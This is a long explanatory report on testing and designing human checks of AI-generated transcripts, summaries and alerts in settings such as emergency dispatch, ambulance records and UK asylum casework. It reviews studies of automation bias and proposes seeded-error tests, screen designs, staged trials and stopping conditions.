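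Fluent text may make people less suspicious of errors. William Small, who led the New York study, said in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that AI can convince clinicians that what it presents is correct. This would fit the finding that physicians failed to correct polished drafts, while reviewers corrected speech-recognition notes well. But none of the studies gave people the same errors in both fluent and clumsy text, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It also can't be the whole explanation, because people missed many errors in bare numbers and categories.

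**Accountability.** According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research with the same finding. Money seems to work less well, since Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance of a £0.75 bonus for accuracy and found no meaningful effect. But accountability gives staff a reason to accept a tool's output if they must explain themselves only when they reject it. The child welfare workers faced that incentive for the highest scores and still rejected many wrong recommendations, which suggests that good information can outweigh it.

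These studies differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributed, but they support a rough prediction. People are most likely to rely too much on a tool when it is usually right and they lack the time or knowledge to find the answer themselves. They are most likely to ignore a tool when most of its warnings are false and they already have their own impression of the case. The same dispatcher could do both in one shift, accepting every address in a transcript and dismissing every gas alert, so a centre needs to measure the detection rate separately for each kind of output.

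The source of the advice may matter less than these conditions. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If a centre replaces an AI summary with a colleague's, the operator may be just as easy to mislead.

### What a survey cannot show

Asking staff whether they check would be easier. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 healthcare professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for clinical documents at least once a week. These users reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and 64.3% of them reported having found at least one error that could have affected a patient.

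The 70.3% measures how often people say they check, not how many errors they find. If people check 70% of outputs and catch 80% of the errors in those, they catch 56% of all errors, assuming that errors are equally common in the outputs they skip. If they catch 33% of the errors in the outputs they check, as in the simulation with patient messages, the total falls to 23%. But people may skip mainly safe outputs, in which case they catch more. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show whether people skip checks sensibly or out of complacency.

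Self-reports may also be too favourable, because few clinicians like to admit signing text they haven't read. The 36% who had never found a relevant error may have used the tool for easy tasks or missed the errors.

The survey found that people who trusted the tools more checked less, which fits the experimental results on attitudes. People who had found an error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the others. Finding an error may have made them more careful, but it is just as likely that they found errors because they checked more outputs.

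A survey is still useful alongside a test because it can reveal that night staff rarely open the recording, or that nobody knows how to. The organisation can then test people under their real working conditions rather than those described in its policy.

### Running a seeded-error test

The tester can prepare the material as they would to test an automated evaluator, by correcting real outputs against their sources and then introducing errors into some of them. If the outputs were not corrected first, an operator who found a mistake in the original output would appear to have raised a false alarm.

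The planted errors should resemble those the tool made in the earlier tests of transcripts and summaries. Each altered output should contain one error, so that it is clear what the operator caught. A test of alerts should include false alerts and missed emergencies.

The tester keeps a correct version of every altered output and randomly gives half of the operators the altered version and half the correct one, so that any difference in what they do comes from the error and not from a difficult call. A third group can work from the source with no AI output, which shows whether operators would have noticed the gas leak on their own. The main mammography experiment lacked this comparison. If the same people have to work both with and without the tool, the tester should leave enough time between the two sessions for them to forget the cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader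 bias in breast cancer screening*, left six weeks between the two readings.

Operators should have the same screens, time limits and interruptions in the test as in live work. If they can normally question the caller, an actor can play the caller, because a recording can't repeat a house number on request. The sample should include new staff and night staff, not only volunteers.

The tester should score what operators do, not whether they seemed suspicious. An address error counts as caught only if the ambulance goes to the right house or the crew learns of the correction soon enough for it to matter, so noticing the error after the crew has arrived doesn't count.

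In the invented results below, 30 dispatchers each reviewed 50 call summaries, six of which contained a seeded error. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of output | Number | Result | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong house number | 60 | 48 caught | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Invented statement | 60 | 36 caught | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| Missing hazard | 60 | 15 caught | 25% | 16% to 37% |
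| Correct summary | 1,320 | 13 spoiled | 1% | 0.6% to 1.7% |

The dispatchers caught 99 of the 180 errors, or 55%, but the test contained equal numbers of each type of error, and the live tool won't produce them in equal numbers. The value used for d should therefore reflect the live tool's mix of errors. If 70% of its serious errors are missing hazards, 20% are invented statements and 10% are wrong house numbers, the detection rate is 37.5%.

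At an error rate of 2%, the check would remove errors from 0.75% of all summaries and add new ones to nearly 1%. Before calling the check a safeguard, the centre would have to find out what the 13 summaries to which operators added errors had in common. The check could still be worthwhile if most of those changes were harmless, so the tester should grade the harm of the operators' mistakes as well as the tool's.

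The ranges are also somewhat too narrow because they treat all 60 errors of each type as independent. If ten dispatchers catch everything and ten catch almost nothing, testing another 30 people could give a very different result. The report should show how results vary between people, but managers shouldn't use those results to rank individuals, because a dispatcher who catches three errors out of six could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

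### Why the measured rate is probably too high

People tend to read more carefully when they know they are being tested. If they also know that the test contains errors, they will look for them in a way that few could sustain through a twelve-hour shift. The measured detection rate is therefore best treated as close to the best that people would achieve in ordinary work. If that rate is too low, the check doesn't work, but a high rate is weaker evidence that it does.

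The share of faulty outputs causes a similar problem. It is 12% in the example, and a dispatcher who finds two errors in the first ten summaries will expect more. A share of 1% would be more realistic, but 180 seeded errors would then require 18,000 reviews. A practical compromise is to give one group a set in which 20% of the summaries are faulty and another group a set in which 4% are. If the second group's detection rate is clearly lower, the rate is probably lower still in live work.

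The organisation can avoid both problems by planting occasional errors in live work without announcing when. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards. Staff should know that the practice exists and that nobody will be disciplined for a miss, or they may reasonably see it as a trap.

Seeding errors into live work is safe only if the system can stop each one before anyone acts on it. A draft police report can contain a seeded error if the software reveals it when the officer tries to sign. Live dispatch screens should not contain them, because a crew may leave for the wrong house before the correction appears, and the delay could be fatal. For live emergency calls, the centre has to rely on simulations and on comparing a random sample of past outputs with their recordings. When a reviewer finds an error this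 way, they can see whether the dispatcher caught it. There will be few such cases, but the errors are real and the dispatchers didn't know that anyone would check.

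## Designing a check that fits the time available

Careful operators can still have a low detection rate if they have only five seconds to check, or if finding the recording on their screen takes longer than the call. In such cases, a better check may help more than further training. The kind of check that is possible depends largely on how much time the operator has.

| Time available | Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
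|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Ask the caller to repeat the critical items | Wrong or invented items on the list | Anything not on the list |
| About a minute | Open the part of the source behind a critical item | Fabrications and distortions in that item | Most omissions |
| Longer | List the needed facts from the source, then compare the whole text with it | Fabrications, distortions and omissions | Facts whose importance the reviewer doesn't recognise |

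### Seconds: asking the caller

A frightened caller may say yes to "Is that 62 Elm Street?" even if the address is wrong, so it is safer to ask for the house number digit by digit. The dispatcher should listen to the answer rather than read it from the live transcript, because the program may get it wrong again. If the caller has the wrong address, as a visitor to the house might, repeating it won't help, but checking the phone's location may.

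A dispatcher might confirm only the address before sending a crew, then ask about weapons and other dangers while the crew is on its way. The dispatcher can also find omissions by asking about people or dangers the summary doesn't mention, such as "Is anyone else in the house unwell?"

Little research has directly tested reading AI-transcribed details back to callers, so a centre would have to measure what share of errors this catches in simulations with actors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it had few cases to compare. However, people under time pressure seemed to move their answers closer to the AI's wrong advice. So a dispatcher in a hurry will probably do better with a question that has a short factual answer than with an instruction to judge whether the summary seems right.

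### A minute: opening the source passage

An operator who has a minute can check a critical item against the part of the source it came from. Software can find that passage or write an explanation of why the item is right or wrong. An explanation is quicker to read, but an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) suggests that it is less useful for finding errors.

The researchers recruited 162 members of the public to check facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article had five facts to check, such as the study's location and main finding. The model had made no errors, so the researchers generated plausible wrong answers, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw.

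Each participant judged 15 answers with one of three aids. One group had the full articles, another saw only the three paragraphs whose words best matched each answer, and the third saw only a language model's explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check the answer, but they had instructed that model to justify it. The model still sometimes produced arguments against wrong answers.

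| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Accepted right answers count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

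accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2d − 1).

For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 is −0.057, which gives a detection rate, d, of about 40%.

The explanation group was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either of the other groups, although the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy could therefore miss the problem. Members of the explanation group were just as confident in their judgements, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. They also rated their aid as more useful than the full-article group rated theirs. Staff who try several designs may therefore prefer one that makes them miss more errors.

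Passages have a drawback too, because people who see them still reject many correct outputs. If a tool made errors in 20 of 1,000 outputs and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those with passages would catch 16 of the errors but reject about 157 correct outputs. They would probably reject fewer as they learned that the tool was reliable. Even so, a dispatcher who doubts an item should have to ask the caller about it rather than replace it with a guess, so that a needless rejection takes only a few seconds and adds no error.

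For short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three aids. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations and somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though the latter difference could be due to chance. A passage may therefore be enough for a caseworker to check an address, but they probably need the full interview to check a sentence that summarises half of it.

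The participants had no stake in the answers, and professionals might be harder to persuade. An explanation that argued both for and against an answer might also mislead less than one a model wrote to defend it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The explanation group had no article to check against, so the explanations could do little to make checking easier.

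### Making source links worth opening

A source passage helps only if people open it. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some chatbot users admitted that clicking through to a source felt like too much effort, and several wanted to see the relevant excerpt directly. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a design that opens the evidence in place, step by step, and lets readers follow the citations in an excerpt. In a laboratory study, people revised AI-written claims substantially better with this design than with a tool for chatting with papers, with about the same effort.

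The cited passage also has to support the statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined citations in research reports by 14 language models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy scored lowest of the three qualities measured. An operator who sees a link, or opens it and recognises the topic, may wrongly assume that someone has verified the claim.

In a dispatch centre, a link should lead to the audio, because the transcript may contain the same error as the summary. On the Elm Street call, a few seconds of the caller's voice would let a Spanish speaker hear the right house number. An operator who doesn't speak Spanish could send the clip to an interpreter.

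### Longer: finding what the text leaves out

Source links help readers catch fabrications by letting them compare each linked statement with the source. An omitted detail has no statement in the summary to link from. A reader may still find the omitted detail by luck if it is close in the source to something the summary includes. In the earlier call to the nurse advice line, a link from "rash" would take the reader to the father's remark that the rash did not fade under a glass. In the Elm Street call, the daughter's symptoms come near the end, and nothing in the summary links to them.

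A reviewer with enough time, such as a social worker who will sign an assessment tomorrow, can use the two-way comparison from the summary tests. The reviewer checks the summary's statements and also works through a list of needed facts.

The arrangement of documents can help people check a summary of a large case file. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to check summaries of collections of 60 news articles. Everyone had the same links between claims and evidence. One condition showed the articles in a plain list. In two others, software arranged them on a canvas, either by their relation to the summary or by their similarity to one another.

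Average scores on ten tasks rose from 6.33 with the list to 8.61 with either canvas. The canvases made people much better at identifying the articles' topics and estimating how many articles covered a topic, but made no significant difference to finding unsupported claims. An overview of the whole collection therefore seems to help people notice that a summary ignores a large part of it. However, each collection combined two very different subjects, such as crime and sport. A single missing sentence about a child's injury would be much harder to see on such a canvas.

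Software can also make the list of facts. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers working with depositions, which are records of sworn testimony taken before a trial. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers. Another model marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. The lawyer can click a missing fact to read the testimony and decide whether to add the fact to the summary.

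The prototype also checks whether the cited testimony supports each statement in a summary. In one example, the summary mentioned a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited lines confirmed the amount but not that the policy was life insurance, so the software marked the citation as insufficient. Given two summaries of the same deposition, the prototype shows which facts appear in both, only one or neither.

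Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. They report no accuracy figures and no test with lawyers, so it is unknown whether the system helps people catch more errors. The design is still promising because it lists missing facts on the screen, where someone can check them. But if the software leaves a fact off its list, a lawyer who trusts the list may be less likely to look for it.

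*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests a different method, which changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall further if the summary includes that fact. The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair covered a fact and the other omitted it. The result also depended on wording, so the method isn't ready to replace a reviewer.

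Fixed fields are a simpler remedy. If a form has a field for allergies, an omitted allergy leaves a visible gap. Software should never fill that gap with "none" just because the transcript doesn't mention an allergy. Fixed fields cover only the facts that every case needs, so the form also needs an open question, such as "What else could put someone in danger?", to bring out unexpected ones.

### Confidence marks

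Many tools use a percentage or coloured label to indicate how likely an output is to be right. Warren and colleagues tested such marks on 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 milligrams instead of 100. Many answers carried a high or low confidence mark, regardless of whether they were right.

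On average, people rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers marked low-confidence 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The mark therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither effect was large. The experiment measured opinions about a single screenshot, not whether people caught errors while doing a job.

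In the interviews, some people took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An operator who thought the same would miss errors the tool made with high confidence.

Marking only the doubtful words is more promising. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. If a speech-recognition program rated *sesenta* (sixty) and *setenta* (seventy) about equally likely, the dispatcher's screen could highlight the word, which would prompt the dispatcher to ask about the house number.

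Before using such marks, a centre should find out what share of errors they cover. Suppose the software highlights 10% of addresses, and these contain 70% of the address errors. The marks would help dispatchers decide which addresses to ask about, but the other 30% of errors would be in unmarked addresses, which would look safer than before.

### Judging before seeing the output

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people think before accepting AI advice. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but they mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

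Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Outside AI, *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) found that giving people case information in sequence did not protect against contextual bias in criminal risk assessment.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared two ways for clinicians to use AI in diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The two AI groups did not differ statistically significantly overall, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

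Independent judgement may still be useful despite this result. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy. Judging first helps most when the AI is wrong, and with a system this accurate, those cases have little effect on the average score.

Dispatchers who understand the caller can type the address as they hear it without much extra work. The software can hide its version until they finish and then show any differences. This would work less well for a summary, because writing an independent one would take as long as working without the tool.

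### Confirmation clicks and review prompts

A mandatory click on "I have checked this" proves only that someone clicked. There is little direct evidence on such clicks in AI tools, but one reason for caution is that people in the experiment with company emissions tables marked fewer values as wrong when they also had to type the right one. A screen with a one-click "confirm" button and a five-step correction form likewise makes reporting an error more work than confirming.

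A confirmation step works better than a simple click if the operator has to enter information they can get only by checking. For example, a dispatcher could fill in a blank house number with what the caller said, or a nurse could enter the dose from the recording. This takes longer than clicking, so it suits a few critical items. If every item required it, people would probably start copying the answers from elsewhere on the screen.

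Little evidence supports reminders to be careful. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* tested instructions for judging a suspect's guilt in a police case. It did not involve AI. Some of the 293 participants were told to focus on the evidence, some to try to prove themselves wrong, and some to do both. None of the instructions made their judgements more accurate. The paper suggests the instructions may have been too brief to change how people thought.

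*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes more varied results. A checklist that encouraged medical students to reflect on their thinking improved their decisions in written cases, but in another study, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce students' diagnostic errors. Any prompts a centre uses should be specific. A dispatcher prompted to "Ask whether anyone else is ill" may learn a fact that changes the response, whereas "Review this summary carefully" doesn't specify anything to do.

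### A second AI model as checker

A second model can compare an output with its source much faster than a person can. Suppose an operator catches 60% of serious errors and the model catches 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 12% of these errors (0.4 × 0.3), so together they catch 88%. But if the model catches every error that the operator catches, together they catch only 70%.

The true figure is probably below 88% because some errors are hard for everyone. In an invented example where half the errors are easy and half are hard, the operator catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while the model catches 95% and 45%. Their overall rates are still 60% and 70%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they catch 99.5% of the easy errors and 61.5% of the hard ones, or 80.5% in total.

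The operator must also act on the model's warnings. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system in which one model answered questions and another checked each claim. After automatic correction, only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error. But only about 45% to 51% of the checker's objections identified real hallucinations, and two checkers agreed only moderately (kappa about 0.5). If people saw all these objections, they might learn to dismiss them, as may have happened with the Copenhagen alerts.

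Operators may also check less carefully if they know that a model has already checked the text. If their detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, the combined rate would be 79%, even if their misses were independent of the model's.

Overlap matters less if the two checkers are good at finding different kinds of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on clinical notes in which they had deliberately removed, added or altered a fact. The checkers scored the flawed note lower than the intact version 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed (guessing would give 50%). Rewording the instructions or having several checkers vote did not solve the problem.

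Dividing the task into steps did help. The software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. Another version, which used a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions failed when the note had lost its main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere. Fox works for a company, Composo, so independent replication would be valuable.

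These rates would produce many false warnings if omissions were rare. If 20 of 1,000 notes had a serious omission, the single prompt would correctly flag about seven of them and wrongly flag about 61 complete notes. It would miss the other 13 notes with omissions, so the absence of a flag would be poor evidence that a note was complete.

People may have a different weakness from the model's. Fox and colleagues note that physicians reviewing drafted patient messages caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. The model could sensibly check every statement in the summary while the person concentrates on what is missing. To test this, a centre can give both the same seeded errors and count how many only the model catches, only the person catches, both catch and neither catches.

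### Seattle's two reviews

The Seattle Fire Department planned a pilot of at least six months, starting in August 2026, in which ambulance crews review AI output twice. A phone or tablet transcribes what crews and patients say. The crew corrects the transcript, and a language model then extracts medical details into a template, with links back to the transcript. The crew reviews these details before pasting them into the patient's record. The crew's own notes remain the "source of truth". The order of the steps may change, according to the department's assessment, which contains no results yet.

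Correcting the transcript first is a good idea because an error corrected there can't spread to the template. The crew has just heard the conversation and may notice a wrong drug name or a missing "not". Their notes are a separate record of any blood pressure or pulse they wrote down. But the crew can't remember every word, and according to the assessment, no recording is in scope. If that means the audio is unavailable afterwards, nobody can replay a disputed sentence.

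Reviewing the template can catch details that the model invented or changed, since the links let the reviewer check each one against the transcript. Empty fields can reveal missing allergies or medicines. However, if the crew overlooked an error in the transcript, the link will lead to the same error and appear to confirm it. A fact that doesn't fit any field, such as a patient's remark that she is afraid to go home, may also be left out.

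The assessment counts the two reviews as two human checks, but they aren't independent if the same tired paramedic does both. Ambulance crews have at least two members, so a colleague could do the second review. The department also expects the app to record times more accurately than the notes, which it says are sometimes estimated or misspelled. The crew therefore needs a rule for when the app and the notes differ, since it can't use the notes to settle the details that the app is meant to improve.

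Pasting can also put a correct detail in the wrong field or the wrong patient's record. Both reviews happen before pasting, so neither can catch this error, but a quick look at the finished record could.

### A redesigned dispatch screen

The proposed layout below combines these ideas, and a centre would need to test it with seeded errors. It uses the Elm Street call, in which the dispatcher speaks no Spanish.

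The address is at the top in large type, with the words "not confirmed by caller". The dispatcher can send an ambulance immediately, and the crew's screen shows the same warning. The dispatcher can press a button next to the address to ask for the house number in Spanish, one digit at a time. The caller answers "*siete, dos*", and the dispatcher sees "7, 2" beside the original 62. The dispatcher selects 72, and the crew has to acknowledge the change. If the crew doesn't respond within a few seconds, the screen prompts the dispatcher to radio them.

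Four short questions appear below the address: whether the patient is breathing normally, whether anyone is giving chest compressions, whether anyone else is unwell, and whether there is a weapon or other danger. Each is marked "not asked", "yes", "no" or "unclear". The software can suggest an answer and show the caller's words, but only the dispatcher can change the status. The software does not display a message that a call contains "no hazards".

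The summary is on the right. Selecting a statement opens the translated passage beside it, where the dispatcher can play the audio or send the clip to an interpreter. The screen shows no confidence percentages or AI-written explanations. If the software finds no passage to support a statement, it removes the statement from the summary and turns it into a question. For example, "Caller is giving CPR" becomes "Is anyone giving chest compressions?" If the caller says no, the dispatcher starts CPR instructions.

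A second model reads the whole transcript for dangers that the summary omits. It can show one line at a time, in the caller's translated words, so that doubtful warnings don't fill the screen. In this call, the line reads "My daughter has had a headache and has been vomiting since we lit the heater". If the model misses it, the question about whether anyone else is unwell still gives the caller a chance to mention it. Once the dispatcher knows about the heater, they can warn the family and the crew about possible carbon monoxide. A small indicator shows whether the transcription, translation and second model are working.

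## Running a trial and monitoring the tool in use

A new tool or screen can do well in a simulation and still fail on a Saturday night, when calls are queuing and half the shift is new. It is safer to let operators act on the output gradually, starting where errors can't hurt anyone. *Governing AI in emergency communications*, an opinion piece by a Californian police chief, Ramos, recommends that 911 centres adopt AI in phases so that they can test and refine a tool at each step. This isn't evidence from a trial, but the advice makes sense because centres can learn things at each stage that they couldn't learn from the earlier ones.

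### Five stages and when to stop

| Stage | Question | Main measures | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | How often is the tool wrong, and how often do people notice? | Error rate and detection rate for each critical item and group of callers | Serious errors exceed the limit in any group |
| Silent running | Does the tool work as well on live calls? | Error rate by group, delay, share of calls processed, number of alerts | Errors clearly exceed those on past cases, or outputs arrive too late to use |
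| Supervised pilot | What do operators do with the output? | Serious errors acted on, time to action, workload, results by group | Someone comes to serious harm, or errors acted on reach the limit |
| Randomised or staggered comparison | Is the work better with the tool than without it? | The same measures with and without the tool | Harm is clearly greater with the tool, overall or in any group |
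| Wider use | Do the results last? | Random audits, corrections, incidents, repeat tests | Audit errors reach the limit, or a new version fails its test |

In silent running, the tool processes live calls while dispatchers work without seeing its output, and reviewers score the output afterwards. This reveals crashes, overloads and delays that a test on stored recordings can miss. In Copenhagen, silent running could have revealed the overloaded servers before dispatchers saw any alerts. The centre should decide beforehand what a reviewer must do if the tool flagged an emergency that the dispatcher missed. If the patient may still need help, someone has to ring them, even if that slightly changes the results.

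During a supervised pilot, a few operators act on the tool's output while a reviewer compares every output with its source. On an emergency call, the reviewer has to point out a wrong address at once, so the centre cannot tell whether the dispatcher would have caught it. The centre has to use simulations to measure how often dispatchers catch such errors. When a decision takes days, the reviewer can wait until the operator has finished, then correct any missed error before the decision takes effect.

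The pilot should measure time to action from the start of the call or case. Measuring only reading time may overstate the savings, because it leaves out the time operators later spend on corrections. The workload measure should also include reviewers' time.

Only a comparison with people working without the tool can show whether it helps. Randomising individual calls gives a precise result, but operators may carry habits between calls with the tool and calls without it, as may have happened in Copenhagen. In a staggered rollout, called a stepped wedge, teams receive the tool on dates drawn by lot, and the organisation compares them with teams still waiting. Gan and Gan propose this design for studying whether reviewers lose skill, since some teams will have used the tool for much longer than others. The analysis has to allow for the calendar month, because more teams have the tool in later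 months and other things change over the same period.

The organisation should write down numerical stopping conditions before it sees any results. Suppose a centre will tolerate operators acting on a serious error in 0.5% of outputs, an average of 2.5 such errors in a pilot of 500 outputs. If it stops the pilot at the sixth such error, it has about a 4% chance of stopping a tool whose rate is at that limit and about a 93% chance of stopping one with a rate of 2%.

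Each group of callers also needs its own limit on serious errors. Three serious errors in 500 outputs is a rate of 0.6%, but if all three occurred in the 50 translated calls, the rate for those calls is 6%. After a death or serious injury, the centre should pause the pilot until it knows whether the tool contributed. Someone whose own project doesn't depend on the result should decide whether to restart the pilot.

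### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. A tool called Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to condense them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the tool in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available.

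| | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, May to June 2024 | 60 | 15 |
| Caseworkers, September to October 2024 | 45 | 15 |
| Cases logged over both phases | 334 | 95 |

Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 minutes without one. But caseworkers logged the information themselves, and only for about three cases each per eight-week phase, so some may have recorded only part of their work. The evaluation doesn't describe random assignment, so the groups may also have differed in experience or in the difficulty of their cases.

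Twenty-six users answered a survey after the first phase. Of these, 77% said that the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using them. Only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in them. Only six users replied after the second phase, and the department excluded their answers.

Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked all of them for accuracy. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible way to protect claimants in an early pilot, but it meant the pilot couldn't show how many of the faulty summaries caseworkers would have caught. With a fault rate of 9%, undetected faults would affect 1.8% of cases if caseworkers caught 80% of faulty summaries, and 6.3% if they caught 30%.

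Removing the faulty summaries probably also made the time saving look larger. A caseworker who spots an error has to go back to the transcript and may trust the rest of the summary less. The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' time. If, hypothetically, a specialist spent 20 minutes comparing each summary with its transcript, the department would have saved only three minutes per case.

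### Why the pilot could not establish unchanged quality

The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers had scored a sample of decisions in Calibre, the department's quality-assurance system, and a similar share passed in both groups. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases and 60% had passed in each group, the true difference could have been as large as 11 percentage points in either direction. The department would have needed about 1,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 60% to 55%.

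The scores may not have been reliable either. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the UK's borders and immigration inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the 12 months to October 2025 met the department's quality standard. The department's own figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers who checked the technical specialists' work on decisions found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory, and some units weren't doing these checks. These figures cover a period that began after the pilot's cases, so they don't show that the pilot's scores were wrong, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on those scores.

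None of the reviewers' reasons for failing a decision mentioned the tool, but the reviewers might not have recognised its influence. If a summary leaves out an arrest and the caseworker then fails to consider it, a reviewer may record only that the caseworker overlooked the arrest.

The department interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People can be poor judges of this, as with the physicians who called AI-drafted messages trustworthy and missed most of the faulty ones. Even if all 11 were right and were a fair sample, 11 is few enough that the summaries could still have influenced nearly a quarter of caseworkers.

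The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits, warning that the pilots gave only an indication of what a full rollout might look like, that the two units were not representative and that self-reported data might contain errors and biases. Outcomes didn't differ significantly for the most common nationality, but the numbers were too small to test for differences between all groups of claimants. The department recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously and evaluating it fully after deployment.

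### A better design

Asylum decisions take long enough for a trial to include faulty summaries without harming claimants. A specialist would compare each summary with its transcript, as in the pilot, but withhold the result until the caseworker had drafted a decision. The specialist would then check whether any error had affected the draft and, if so, correct the draft before the department issued the decision. If 36 of 400 summaries were faulty and caseworkers caught 18, the detection rate would be 50%, with a range of about 34% to 66%. Seeded errors could provide more examples of the most dangerous kinds.

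The department could randomly choose which cases receive a summary, separately for each interview language. The same caseworkers would then handle cases with and without summaries, and differences between units would largely cancel out. Software could record how long caseworkers spent on each case and which transcript pages they opened, so the results wouldn't depend on memory. Reviewers would score each decision against the full transcript without knowing whether the caseworker had seen a summary.

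Before starting, the department would have to decide how large a fall in quality it needed to rule out. A limit of 5 percentage points would require about 1,500 cases per group, as calculated above. If each review took an hour, reviewing both groups would take 3,000 hours. The tool would save that much time over about 7,800 cases if it really saved 23 minutes on each. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives an average caseload of 17,515 a month, so the tool could make up the review time in about two weeks.

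The department could also have used the rollout to compare units with and without the tool. The core asylum operation has 15 decision-making units, so the department could have given the tool to three more each month, in random order. The rollout would have taken five months and allowed a comparison in every month but the last. But *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, which campaigns for the department to suspend the tool, states that all asylum caseworkers received it from April 2026.

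As a result, nobody can easily tell how the tool has affected productivity. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's finding that monthly initial decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't support ministers' claims of greater efficiency, but changes in staffing, policy or the mix of asylum claims could also explain them. Comparing units that had the tool with units still waiting for it would have helped to separate these causes.

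### What the department has said and found since

In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, the minister then responsible for asylum answered a question about error rates with two figures from the pilot, 9% and 23%. Specialists rejected 9% of summaries in 2024, but the 23% is the share of users who lacked full confidence, which is not an error rate. Eight days later, Norris wrote that the tool was operational and that the approach to ongoing evaluation and feedback was still "being set out". It is better to agree on monitoring and stopping conditions before launch, when nobody yet depends on the tool.

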